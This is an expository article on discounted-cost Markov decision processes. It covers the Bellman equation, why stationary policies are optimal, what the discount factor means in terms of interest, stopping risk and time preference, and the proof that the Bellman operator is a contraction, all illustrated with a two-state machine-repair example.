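# Discounted infinite-horizon costs and stationary policies in Markov decision processes

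## What is being minimised, and what is a stationary policy?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of someone controlling a random system one step at a time. In each period the controller sees the system's state, picks an action and incurs a cost, and the system then moves randomly to its next state. Operations researchers began to study such problems in the late 1940s and 1950s, often to manage inventories, and the model is now also used in economics, engineering and health care. The controller wants to minimise the expected sum of all future costs, with later costs given less weight by a discount factor below one. A stationary policy is a fixed rule that chooses each action from the current state alone. Under fairly broad conditions, some stationary policy does as well as any policy that uses the full history or changes over time.

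### The model and its cost

An MDP consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a cost c(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s'. None of these changes with time. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier events don't help predict the next state. In the basic case, there are finitely many states and actions.

For example, a machine can be either good or worn. A good machine costs 0 in the current period, and in the next period it is still good with probability 0.8 and worn with probability 0.2. The owner of a worn machine can either run it at a cost of 2, in which case it stays worn, or repair it at a cost of 8, in which case it is good in the next period.

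Let π stand for the owner's plan, or policy. Its cost from a starting state s is the expected discounted sum

J_π(s) = E[ c(s_0,a_0) + β c(s_1,a_1) + β² c(s_2,a_2) + … ] = E[ Σ β^t c(s_t,a_t) ], with s_0 = s,

where β is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that may reflect an interest rate or the chance that the process stops. For the machine β = 0.9, so a repair bill of 8 that falls due next period counts as 7.2 today. The expectation runs over infinite paths of states and actions. The policy and the transition probabilities together fix the probability of every finite stretch of such a path, and a standard result, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, extends these to the whole path.

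An infinite sum of costs need not be finite, and without discounting the machine would cost an infinite amount under either action. Discounting makes the sum finite when costs are bounded. If no cost exceeds C in absolute value, the sum is at most C + βC + β²C + …, which equals C/(1−β). For the machine, C is 8 and the bound is 80. This bound is loose, since running a worn machine forever costs only 2/(1−0.9) = 20. By the same reasoning, costs from period H onwards add at most β^H C/(1−β). For the machine, all costs after the first hundred periods add at most about 0.002.

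Many authors maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, and Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) point out that all the results stay the same. Adding the same constant to every cost does not change the ranking of policies either, so the 0 for a good machine is only a baseline.

### Four classes of policy

The most general policies are history-dependent. At date t, such a policy assigns a probability to each action based on the full history (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_t). A Markov policy assigns these probabilities using only the current state and the date. A randomised stationary policy uses only the current state, so the controller draws an action from the same probabilities whenever the system is in state s. A deterministic stationary policy, written μ, always takes the action μ(s) in state s. Each class contains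 the next. "Stationary" alone means deterministic stationary.

The table gives five policies for the machine, each with the narrowest class it belongs to and its expected discounted cost.

| What the owner does with a worn machine | Narrowest class | Cost from worn | Cost from good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repairs it | Deterministic stationary | 18.98 | 12.20 |
| Always runs it | Deterministic stationary | 20.00 | 12.86 |
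| Tosses a fair coin each period | Randomised stationary | 19.18 | 12.33 |
| Repairs it at dates 0, 2, 4, …, otherwise runs it | Markov | 19.04 | 12.27 |
| Runs it for one period after it wears out, then repairs it | History-dependent | 19.20 | 12.34 |

With N states and M actions, there are M^N deterministic stationary policies (Ogawara, 1964, *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*), so ten states and three actions give 59,049. The machine has only two, because there is nothing to decide when it is in the good state. The set of all policies is much larger, and is uncountable even for the machine. Each of the machine's deterministic Markov policies is an infinite string of "run" and "repair", one entry per date, and there are as many such strings as real numbers.

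A history-dependent policy may also require the controller to store the entire past. A randomised policy needs a new random draw at every visit to a state, which Grand-Clément observes is awkward to explain when the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments.

### Why the date or the past might seem to matter

A newcomer has good reasons to doubt that two rules could stand in for uncountably many policies. One is that the best action changes over time when the end date is known. Suppose the owner will scrap the machine after a fixed number of periods. A repair costs 8 and running the worn machine costs 2, so a repair is worthwhile only if it saves more than 6 in discounted later costs. In the last period there are no later costs, so the owner should run the machine. With nine periods left, counting the current one, the discounted savings are 5.96, so the owner should still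 run it. With ten left, they are 6.09, so the owner should repair it. The best plan is therefore a Markov policy that depends on the date. On an infinite horizon the end never gets closer, so this reason for the action to depend on the date disappears. That does not yet rule out a date-dependent policy that does better than every fixed rule.

In an MDP, the controller knows the transition probabilities, so an owner who has paid for three repairs in quick succession learns nothing from them about the chance of a fourth. If the figure of 0.8 were only a guess, the owner could reasonably suspect a bad machine. Grand-Clément gives an example of this kind of uncertainty, in which the controller does not know which of two actions leads to the good state and wants the best guarantee against either possibility. The best stationary policy tosses a coin at every step. A policy with memory gets a strictly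 better guarantee by tossing the coin once, seeing which state it reaches, and then repeating the action if it worked or switching if it failed.

We also can't assume in advance that a single policy is cheapest from every starting state. The cheapest policy for an owner who starts with a good machine might differ from the cheapest policy for one who starts with a worn machine.

### The optimal cost and the Bellman operator

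The benchmark for all these comparisons is the optimal cost function,

J*(s) = inf J_π(s), taken over all policies π, history-dependent ones included.

The optimal cost is an infimum, or greatest lower bound, because nothing so far guarantees that any policy attains it. It is also defined separately for each state, which leaves open whether a single policy could attain it at every state.

To compute J* directly one would have to search the uncountable set. The way round this is to look one period ahead. Let J be any function that assigns a number to each state, and read J(s') as the price of settling all future costs at once from state s'. For a stationary policy μ define

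(T_μ J)(s) = c(s,μ(s)) + β Σ P(s'|s,μ(s)) J(s'), summed over s'.

This is the expected cost of following μ for one period and then paying the settlement price, discounted by one period. If the controller may choose the action freely in that one period, the result is the Bellman operator,

(TJ)(s) = min over a of { c(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) J(s') }.

A policy is greedy for J if, in each state, it picks an action that attains this minimum. The Bellman equation is J = TJ. Its solutions are the fixed points of T, so one more period of optimal choice leaves the cost assigned to each state unchanged.

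If J = 0 for the machine, future costs are zero and the greedy policy runs a worn machine, because 2 is less than 8. Applying T n times to this J gives the minimum cost over n periods, and this calculation produces the switch between nine and ten periods. If J is instead the cost of always running, 12.86 from good and 20 from worn, then running a worn machine for one more period gives 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, but repairing it gives 8 + 0.9 × 12.86 = 19.57. The greedy policy therefore repairs, and J is not a fixed point of T. If J is the cost of always repairing, 12.20 from good and 18.98 from worn, then repairing a worn machine gives 8 + 0.9 × 12.20 = 18.98 and running it gives 2 + 0.9 × 18.98 = 19.08. The minimum is 18.98, so T leaves the worn state's value unchanged. The good state's value is also unchanged, since 0.9 × (0.8 × 12.20 + 0.2 × 18.98) = 12.20, so the cost of always repairing solves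 the Bellman equation.

### Where the theory came from

The earliest result of this type concerned games and came from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper "Stochastic games". Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe its model as the first general dynamic model of a game. In each state, two players with opposed interests choose actions that jointly determine a payment and the probabilities for the next state. According to Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, Shapley assumed that play stops with positive probability at every stage, and proved that the game has a value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* derive that if the stopping probability is always at least s and no payment exceeds M, the expected total is at most M/s. Setting s = 1−β and M = C gives the bound C/(1−β). Discounted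 games are a special case of Shapley's, and an MDP is a discounted game in which only one player has a choice of actions.

Richard Bellman was meanwhile building a general theory of multi-stage decisions. In a September 1953 address, published as *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he argued that a decision-maker needs only a rule that gives the present decision in terms of the present state, not a complete sequence of future decisions. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. He largely relied on "the physical background" of each problem to settle whether the equation for an infinite process has a unique solution. *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) considers when to inspect a machine with several sources of failure, and when to replace its parts, to minimise the expected cost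 per item without discounting. Bellman concludes that the best policy settles down to a steady state as the number of items grows, provided every state leads to every other in one step with at least some fixed positive probability. The two-state machine above fails that condition because a worn machine that the owner keeps running never becomes good.

Ronald Howard's book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) gave a practical method for solving the finite problem by improving a stationary policy step by step. David Blackwell's "Discrete dynamic programming" (1962) set out the finite model with a discount factor β. In its abstract, reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell credits Howard with solving the case β < 1. Ogawara remarked that Howard's method seemed to assume that an optimal policy repeats the same decision rule, and used Blackwell's theorems to prove that if a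 sequence of rules is optimal, then repeating its first rule for ever is optimal too. Ogawara considered only sequences of rules fixed in advance, so the proof compared stationary policies with Markov policies but not with policies that depend on the past. Blackwell's "Discounted dynamic programming" (1965) extended the theory to general state spaces, where new difficulties appear.

### The theorem for finite problems

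The modern form of the central theorem, which Grand-Clément calls the fundamental theorem of MDPs, covers all policies. For finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below one, it states the following, with costs in place of rewards.

- The Bellman equation J = TJ has exactly one solution, and that solution is J*.
- Some deterministic stationary policy μ satisfies J_μ(s) = J*(s) for every state s at once.
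- A deterministic stationary policy has this property if and only if it is greedy for J*.

In the machine example, the cost of always repairing solves the Bellman equation, so it is J*. No policy has an expected cost below 18.98 starting from a worn machine, even if it varies with time, chooses actions at random or depends on past states and actions.

J* is unique, but more than one policy can be optimal. If a repair cost 59/7, or about 8.43, running and repairing a worn machine would be equally good, and every policy, stationary or not, would cost 20 starting from a worn machine. The theorem's third statement concerns policies that are optimal from every starting state. A policy that is optimal from one starting state may choose badly in states it never reaches from there, and then it is not greedy for J*.

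The claim that the equation has only one solution needs a proof, as does the claim that a policy cannot do better by using the date or the past. The choice of a single constant β also needs a reason, since the theorem takes it as given. The result depends on its hypotheses. *Quantized Stationary Control Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes deterministic stationary policies as optimal for "a large class" of discounted problems rather than all of them. With infinitely many actions the minimum in TJ may not exist, with unbounded costs the Bellman equation can have false solutions, and as β approaches one the bound C/(1−β) grows without limit.

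## Where does the discount factor come from?

The theorem for finite problems holds whatever β stands for, but the modeller's reason for choosing β determines what the costs must measure and whether a single constant is appropriate. A modeller may discount later costs because money earns interest, because the process may stop, or because people may care less about what happens later. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare discounting across biology, economics and machine learning and find much the same origins: impatience, the risk of losing a reward while waiting for it, and a measure of value that changes over time, as money does under inflation.

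### Interest

If money earns interest at rate ρ per period, then 1/(1+ρ) set aside today grows to 1 by the next period. A bill of 1 due next period is therefore equivalent to a bill of β = 1/(1+ρ) today, and a bill of 1 due in n periods is equivalent to a bill of β^n today. In 1962, Blackwell defined β as the number for which a unit of income n days ahead is worth β^n today. The machine's β of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of 1/0.9 − 1, or about 11.1% per period.

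On this reading, J_π(s) is a present value, the amount the owner would have to set aside today to cover all future bills on average. An owner who always runs a worn machine pays 2 now and in every later period. A fund of 20 covers this exactly, because the 18 left after each payment grows back to 20 by the next period.

The interest rate has to match the length of the period. Interest of 5% a year gives β = 0.952 for yearly decisions and β = 0.996 for monthly ones. Keeping β at 0.952 after moving from yearly to monthly decisions would in effect imply an interest rate of almost 80% a year. The rate also has to match the units of cost, which must be constant prices because c(s,a) does not change with time. If prices rise by 2% a year and the bank pays 5%, a repair that costs 8 today will cost 8.16 next year, which has a present value of 7.77. The right β is then 1.02/1.05, or about 0.971.

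If the discount factor comes from interest, the modeller must assume that costs are sums of money and that the owner can borrow and lend at the same constant rate. The owner discounts next year's bill because less money set aside today will pay it, whether or not the future matters less.

### The chance of stopping

Now suppose that money earns no interest, but after each period the process stops permanently with probability 1−β, regardless of the state, the action and the past. For example, the machine's owner loses the only customer for its output. Costs end when the process stops, and the owner adds them up without discounting. For every policy, the expected total equals the discounted cost over an infinite horizon.

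To prove this, let L be the number of periods that the process lasts. The owner pays the cost at date t only if L > t, which means that the process has survived t chances to stop, so P(L > t) = β^t. Imagine that the states and actions continue after the process stops, but free of charge, and write 1{L > t} for a quantity that equals 1 if L > t and 0 otherwise. Then

E[ Σ c(s_t,a_t) over t < L ] = Σ E[ 1{L > t} c(s_t,a_t) ] = Σ P(L > t) E[ c(s_t,a_t) ] = Σ β^t E[ c(s_t,a_t) ] = J_π(s),

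where the last three sums run over all dates t = 0, 1, 2, …. The first step exchanges a sum and an expectation, which is legitimate because the terms add up to at most C/(1−β) in absolute value. The second step uses the independence of L from the states and actions. A history-dependent policy does not upset this independence. While the process is running, its history tells the owner nothing about L except that the end has not come yet.

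The mean horizon follows from the same probabilities:

E[L] = Σ P(L > t) = 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1−β).

For β = 0.9, the process lasts ten periods on average, so running a worn machine at 2 a period again has an expected total cost of 20. But about 35% of such processes last more than ten periods, and about 12% last more than twenty.

If a process has the same chance of stopping in every period, its remaining time has the same distribution at every date. A process expected to last ten periods at the start is still expected to last ten more after surviving five. With a known scrapping date, the remaining time would shrink each period.

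The main assumption here is that the chance of stopping is constant. If customers are more likely to leave when the machine is worn, no single β works, and the modeller has to build the stopping into the transition probabilities, as Shapley's games allow. The cost of stopping then matters too. If stopping is free, an owner who has costs but no income may prefer whichever action drives the customers away. When the chance of stopping is constant, a closing charge K adds exactly K to the expected cost of every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best.

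The survival reading also relies more on expected cost. With interest and no stopping, always running a worn machine has a present value of exactly 20. With stopping and no interest, the total cost is 2L, which has a mean of 20 but a standard deviation of about 19. A risk-averse owner would prefer the first, although J is the same for both. If interest and stopping both apply, their discount factors multiply, so an interest rate of 5% and a 5.5% chance of stopping give β = 0.945/1.05 = 0.9.

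Mortality is an old explanation for human impatience. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace it to the Scottish economist John Rae, who observed in 1834 that people in healthy countries and safe jobs were thriftier, while sailors and soldiers spent freely. But according to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in people and animals.

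### Preference

The remaining reading takes β as a description of what someone wants. Costs are now losses of well-being, or utility, and β is the weight on utility one period later. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote down this model in a short article of 1937, "A Note on Measurement of Utility". In discrete time, a person who receives outcomes x_1, x_2, x_3, … maximises

u(x_1) + β u(x_2) + β² u(x_3) + …,

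and setting the cost equal to −u turns this into the problem of minimising discounted cost. As Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, explains, Samuelson was mainly after a way to measure utility, by observing how people spread their spending over time. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum and, as Frederick and colleagues report, disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists adopted the formula anyway, and it replaced a century of writing about the separate psychological motives for impatience with one number.

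Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started instead from conditions on how a person ranks plans, which are infinite sequences of outcomes, and showed that these conditions imply impatience for broad classes of plans. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version. Let x and y be plans, and let (e, x) be the plan that gives outcome e first and then x, starting one period later. The two main axioms are as follows.

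- **Initial-tradeoff independence.** (e, f, x) is at least as good as (g, h, x) if and only if (e, f, y) is at least as good as (g, h, y). Trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes afterwards.
- **Stationarity.** (e, x) is at least as good as (e, y) if and only if x is at least as good as y. Delaying two plans by one period, with the same outcome put in front of both, does not reverse their ranking.

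The theorem also assumes that the person can rank all the plans consistently, that the first period matters, and that small changes in finitely many outcomes or in a constant tail do not change the ranking abruptly. Two more conditions, described below, deal with the distant future. The theorem's conditions all hold exactly when discounted utility represents the ranking, with a continuous, nonconstant u and a unique β between 0 and 1.

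The proof begins with plans that are constant from some date on. By independence, a person can rank outcomes in periods 1 and 2 without looking at later periods. Adding a common first outcome and applying stationarity extends this to periods 2 and 3, then to periods 3 and 4, and so on. Stationarity also lets the person rank outcomes from any period onwards without looking at earlier ones. A theorem that William Gorman published in 1968 applies to these overlapping groups of periods and shows that the value of a plan can be written as a sum V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + …, with a separate function for each period.

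Applying stationarity a second time shows that the discount factor is constant. Putting the same outcome in front of every plan leaves the ranking unchanged but moves x_1 to period 2, where it contributes V_2(x_1), and x_2 to period 3, where it contributes V_3(x_2). So V_2(x_1) + V_3(x_2) + … ranks plans exactly as V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + … does. Two such sums that give the same ranking can differ only by a common positive multiple and by added constants, which we can set to zero. Hence there is a single β > 0 such that V_(t+1) = βV_t for every t. Writing u for V_1 gives V_t = β^(t−1) u.

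It remains to show that β is below one. Let R(e) be the value of receiving e for ever, so R(e) = u(e) + βR(e). If β were 1, u(e) would be zero for every outcome, and the decision maker would be indifferent between all of them. If β were above 1, R(e) would equal u(e)/(1−β) with a negative denominator, so getting a better outcome for ever would be worse. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. Their tail robustness condition rules out this reversal. It requires that a plan strictly better or worse than receiving e for ever remain so when e replaces all its outcomes after some sufficiently late date. Impatience therefore depends on both the two main axioms and an assumption that limits the influence of the remote future.

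The flaw that Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired concerns which plans a person has to rank. Koopmans wanted one real-valued function to rank them all, with values that fill an interval. Suppose that outcomes are amounts of money and u has no upper bound. Then some plan gives more than 1/β^(t−1) units of utility in each period t, so every period adds more than 1 to the discounted sum, which is infinite. Such plans must rank above all plans with a finite sum. The plans with finite sums have no highest value, because one can always improve the first outcome slightly, and the plans with infinite sums have no lowest value, because one can always make some outcome slightly worse. An interval cannot split into a lower part with no largest member and an upper part with no smallest member, so one part must be empty. Constant plans have finite sums, so no plan can have an infinite sum, and u must be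 bounded. Koopmans had stated the result only for bounded plans and had speculated about extending it, without noticing this consequence.

The fix is to have the person rank only plans with finite discounted utility. Defining these plans in terms of u would be circular, because u is supposed to be derived from the axioms. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead require each plan to be tail robust and exactly as good as some constant plan. Both conditions refer only to preferences. The utility function can then be any continuous, non-constant function, bounded or unbounded.

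Independence over time is hard to defend as psychology. Frederick and colleagues quote both Samuelson and Koopmans conceding this, and Samuelson's example was that yesterday's wine affects how much one wants wine today. An MDP can often handle this by recording yesterday's wine in the state, since c(s,a) may depend on anything in the state. Uncertainty about the future is harder to handle this way. Koopmans assumed that the future is known with certainty, as Traeger (2012) points out in *Once Upon a Time Preference*. An MDP also averages over random outcomes, which is a further assumption about attitudes to risk.

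### Stationary preferences and stationary policies

Stationarity of preferences is about how someone ranks plans, and it does not guarantee that a stationary policy is optimal. An owner with a constant β has stationary preferences, but may well need a rule that changes with the date if the owner knows that the price of repairs will double next year. Conversely, if repairs were free, always repairing a worn machine would be optimal however the owner weighted later periods.

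Stationary preferences nevertheless remove one reason for a policy to change. At date t, the owner compares the remaining costs by c_t + βc_{t+1} + β²c_{t+2} + …. This is the original sum from date t onwards divided by β^t, which is positive, so the ranking does not change. The owner at date 50 therefore agrees with what the owner at date 0 wanted for date 50. Fievet shows that Samuelson had already noticed this agreement between the decisions people plan at the start and those they make by planning afresh at every moment, discounting from that moment. In an MDP the costs and transition probabilities do not depend on the date either, so an owner who finds the machine worn at date 50 faces the same problem as at date 0. With discount weights other than powers of a constant, the relative weight of two dates generally changes as they come closer, which can reverse the owner's preferences. *Decoupling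 Time and Risk* (2026) notes that a stationary policy cannot capture these reversals.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that this argument conflates. Stationarity concerns preferences held on a single date. Time invariance means that preferences depend only on how far away outcomes are, not on the calendar date, so a person choosing between a payment now and one in a week would make the same choice next month as today. Time consistency means that the ranking of two payments on fixed dates does not change as time passes. Any two of these properties imply the third. The discounted cost criterion has all three because it uses the same β and the same cost function at every date.

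People often lack at least one of them. Halevy asked students to choose between $100 immediately and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, and to make the same choice for payments in four and five weeks. Four weeks later the students chose again. Halevy analysed the choices of 117 students, and of 59 more in a second version of the experiment. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. One possible reason is that students need cash more in some weeks than in others. The sums were small and the delays short, so the percentages may not carry over to larger decisions, but they suggest that people's preferences should not be assumed to be stationary.

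It is also doubtful that rationality requires a constant discount factor β. Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes wine occasionally but not on consecutive days. This person had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and is certain to have some in nine days. They can reasonably want wine today but not in ten days, and they will still agree with that plan when the tenth day comes. If the state includes recent drinking, a modeller can represent this person with a constant β, and the best policy may then be stationary in the larger state.

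### Should later welfare count for less?

When costs measure people's welfare, the preference reading raises the ethical question of whether well-being should count for less merely because it comes later. Traeger distinguishes this pure time preference from discounting on the grounds that people will be richer, that an individual may die or that society may become extinct. At a rate of 3% a year, a harm in 100 years counts for about one nineteenth as much as the same harm today, and a harm in 200 years for less than one three-hundredth.

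Frank Ramsey argued for a discount rate of zero in 1928, and Traeger lists Arthur Pigou, Roy Harrod, Robert Solow and John Broome among those who later did the same on ethical grounds. The basic argument is that the date of a harm doesn't make it less bad for the person who suffers it, so a planner who is impartial between people should be impartial between dates. Harrod called discounting utility "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Pigou thought people are impatient because "our telescopic faculty is defective" (quoted by Frederick and colleagues), which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. If that is right, a planner has no more reason to copy people's impatience than to copy any other mistake.

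Other economists would rather infer the rate from behaviour than choose it. They argue that a planner who imposes a rate of zero overrides the trade-offs that people make for themselves. They usually infer the rate from saving. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, observe that a consumer with a constant rate of impatience who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit unless the two rates are equal. So in a steady state, the return on capital should equal the rate of pure time preference.

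The inference is less direct in a growing economy. In the standard growth model, which Tannira and Bettencourt include in their comparison, the pure rate equals the net return on capital minus η times the growth rate of consumption, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a return of 5% and growth of 2%, the pure rate is 3% if η = 1 and zero if η = 2.5. Both sides of the dispute can therefore accept the same interest rate. Asking people to choose between sooner and later rewards has not settled the pure rate either. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in the estimates, partly because such choices also reflect uncertainty, changing tastes and other motives.

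Even if everyone's discount rate could be measured perfectly, a planner would still have to combine the preferences of people who discount differently. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that social preferences cannot be stationary unless one person dictates them. They add that if individuals discount at constant rates, we cannot tell from their behaviour whether society should keep time consistency or time invariance.

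Koopmans's axioms rule out β = 1, but this does not settle the dispute in favour of discounting. The axioms apply to plans that never end, for which an undiscounted sum usually diverges. Frederick and colleagues stress that Koopmans did not present the model as ethically plausible, and Traeger lists him among the advocates of a zero rate. Someone who rejects pure time preference can still use a β below one to account for the risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1% a year, β is 0.999 and the mean horizon is 1,000 years.

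Traeger also argues against pure time preference without any ethical premise. Traeger assumes a finite horizon and a decision-maker who dislikes risk in itself, not just fluctuations over time. Two further assumptions are that the ranking of lotteries should not change with the date, and that learning something earlier should have no value to someone who cannot act on it. Under these conditions the pure rate of time preference must be zero, although future utility still gets less weight when uncertainty grows over time. The result depends on the dislike of risk in itself, which the standard discounted expected sum used in an MDP leaves out, so it does not restrict β there.

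The machine's owner is comparing sums of money, and discounting money at the market interest rate does not amount to a strong ethical claim. Discounting welfare at that rate does, so the modeller of a public project has to say whether the costs represent money or welfare.

### A number to tune

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from sampled transitions, β often has none of these meanings. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) says that economists treat the discount factor as part of someone's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a tuning parameter that keeps sums finite and helps the calculation converge. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that the factor should ideally come from the task, but notes that lower values make training more stable even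 when the real objective has no discounting. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the aim was undiscounted success at reaching goals. The researchers tried 0.995, 0.999 and 1, found that 1 did substantially worse, and chose 0.999 over 0.995 because it was closer to the real objective. A policy that is optimal for a tuned β may not be optimal for the original problem.

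## Why does the Bellman equation have exactly one solution when costs are bounded?

The proof works whether the discount factor β comes from an interest rate, a chance of stopping or tuning. It requires only that 0 ≤ β < 1 and that no cost c(s,a) exceeds some number C in absolute value. Under these conditions, the Bellman operator T brings any two different bounded functions closer together. A solution of J = TJ is a function that T leaves unchanged, so if there were two different bounded solutions, T would leave the distance between them unchanged, which is a contradiction. Proving that a solution exists takes longer.

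### The distance between two functions

The set of states may now be infinite, as long as we can list the states one after another, so that the expectation in TJ is still a sum. There may also be infinitely many actions, in which case the minimum in TJ becomes an infimum. A function J is bounded if |J(s)| stays below some fixed number for every state s. The size of a bounded function is its sup norm,

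‖J‖ = sup over s of |J(s)|,

and the distance between two functions J and J' is ‖J − J'‖, their largest disagreement in any state. For the machine, always repairing costs 12.20 from good and 18.98 from worn, and always running costs 12.86 and 20. These differ by 0.65 in the good state and 1.02 in the worn state, so the distance between the two cost functions is 1.02.

If J is bounded, so is TJ. For every action, c(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) J(s') lies between −(C + β‖J‖) and C + β‖J‖, so its infimum over actions does too. We can therefore apply T repeatedly and the result stays bounded. The cost of every policy is also bounded, with absolute value at most C/(1−β).

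### Blackwell's two conditions

T has two properties that together make it a contraction.

- **Monotonicity.** If J(s) ≤ J'(s) in every state, then (TJ)(s) ≤ (TJ')(s) in every state.
- **Discounting.** For any constant k, T(J + k) = TJ + βk.

As before, we can treat J(s') as the price of settling all future costs from state s'. Monotonicity means that raising these prices cannot lower the minimum cost of today's problem. Because β and the probabilities are nonnegative, raising J cannot lower the cost of any action, so it cannot lower the smallest of those costs.

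The discounting condition holds because the transition probabilities add up to one. If the continuation cost assigned to every state rises by k, the expected continuation cost also rises by k, whichever action the controller takes. This adds βk to the total cost of every action today, so the minimum rises by βk and the choice of action stays the same.

Now take any two bounded functions J and J', and let d = ‖J − J'‖. By the definition of d, J ≤ J' + d in every state. Monotonicity and then discounting give

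TJ ≤ T(J' + d) = TJ' + βd.

Exchanging J and J' gives TJ' ≤ TJ + βd. So TJ and TJ' differ by at most βd in every state, which means that

‖TJ − TJ'‖ ≤ β ‖J − J'‖.

An operator with this property is a β-contraction. Wikipedia's *Blackwell's contraction mapping theorem* credits the two conditions to Blackwell's 1965 paper. They are often easy to check, but neither is enough alone. The operator that doubles every function is monotone, but it also doubles distances. With two states, the operator that assigns β(3J(1) − 2J(2)) to both satisfies discounting, since adding k to J adds βk to the result. It is not monotone, because the weight of −2 acts as a negative probability, and it maps the functions (1, −1) and (0, 0), which are 1 apart, to functions 5β apart.

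### The direct proof

The contraction property also follows straight from the formula for T. Light (2026), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, gives this argument for rewards, and for costs it runs as follows. Fix a state s. For every action a,

c(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) J(s') ≥ c(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) J'(s') − βd ≥ (TJ')(s) − βd.

The first inequality holds because J is at least J' − d in every state, so its average is at least the average of J' minus d. The second holds because (TJ')(s) is the infimum over all actions. Since the bound holds for every action, it also holds for the infimum of the left-hand side, so (TJ)(s) ≥ (TJ')(s) − βd. Exchanging J and J' completes the proof. The proof does not require any action to attain the infimum.

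The current cost c(s,a) is the same on both sides, so it cancels. Neither averaging over next states nor minimising over actions can increase the largest difference, and discounting multiplies it by β.

Applying T to the machine's two cost functions leaves the cost of always repairing unchanged and changes the cost of always running from (12.86, 20) to (12.86, 19.57). The distance falls from 1.02 to 0.65, more than the guaranteed 10%. The disagreement in the good state stays at 0.65, which is possible because a contraction only has to reduce the largest disagreement across states. A second application gives (12.78, 19.57) and a distance of 0.59, which before rounding is exactly 0.9 times the previous one, so the guarantee cannot be improved for this machine.

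### Banach's fixed-point theorem

Because T is a contraction, Stefan Banach's 1922 fixed-point theorem implies that T has exactly one bounded fixed point. The sequence J, TJ, T²J, … converges to that fixed point for any bounded starting function J. Here T²J means T(TJ), and so on.

**The iterates get close to each other.** Let D = ‖TJ − J‖ be the length of the first step. Each application of T multiplies the distance between successive iterates by at most β, so ‖Tⁿ⁺¹J − TⁿJ‖ ≤ βⁿD. For any m > n, adding up the steps between them gives

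‖TᵐJ − TⁿJ‖ ≤ (βⁿ + βⁿ⁺¹ + … + βᵐ⁻¹) D ≤ βⁿD/(1−β).

The right-hand side does not depend on m and goes to zero as n grows, so for any chosen distance, all the iterates past some point lie within that distance of each other. This makes them a Cauchy sequence.

**The iterates TⁿJ have a bounded limit.** In each state s, the real numbers (TⁿJ)(s) form a Cauchy sequence, so they converge to a limit F(s). Letting m go to infinity in the bound above gives |F(s) − (TⁿJ)(s)| ≤ βⁿD/(1−β). This bound is the same for every state, so F is bounded and ‖F − TⁿJ‖ goes to zero. The same argument shows that the set of bounded functions is complete, meaning that every Cauchy sequence in the set has a limit in the set.

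**The limit is a fixed point.** For every n, going from TF to F by way of Tⁿ⁺¹J gives

‖TF − F‖ ≤ ‖TF − Tⁿ⁺¹J‖ + ‖Tⁿ⁺¹J − F‖ ≤ β‖F − TⁿJ‖ + ‖Tⁿ⁺¹J − F‖.

Both terms on the right go to zero, and the left-hand side does not depend on n, so it must be zero. Hence TF = F.

**There is no other bounded fixed point.** If J = TJ and J' = TJ', then

‖J − J'‖ = ‖TJ − TJ'‖ ≤ β‖J − J'‖.

A finite number that is not negative can be at most β times itself only if it is zero. So J = J'.

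The same proof works inside any smaller complete set of bounded functions, provided that the set is not empty and T maps it into itself. Light uses this to derive properties of the solution without computing it. Suppose that a machine has many levels of wear, and that whenever J does not decrease with wear, TJ does not either. The functions that do not decrease with wear form a complete set, so the solution is one of them. Showing that the solution strictly increases would need a separate argument, because the strictly increasing functions do not form a complete set. For example, the functions J_n(s) = s/n, where s is the wear level, are strictly increasing but converge to zero as n grows, and the zero function is constant.

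### The cost of a fixed policy

For a stationary policy μ, the operator T_μ involves no minimization and satisfies both of Blackwell's conditions for the same reasons as before. So T_μ is also a β-contraction with exactly one bounded fixed point. Applying T_μ n times to the zero function gives the expected discounted cost of the first n periods under μ. This differs from J_μ, the policy's full expected discounted cost, by at most βⁿC/(1−β), the most that later periods can add, so the iterates converge to J_μ. By Banach's theorem they also converge to the fixed point, so the fixed point is J_μ.

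With finitely many states, the fixed-point equation is a system of linear equations. Let c_μ be the column of costs c(s,μ(s)), let P_μ be the matrix of transition probabilities under μ, and let I be the identity matrix. Then J_μ = c_μ + βP_μJ_μ, which rearranges to

J_μ = (I − βP_μ)⁻¹ c_μ.

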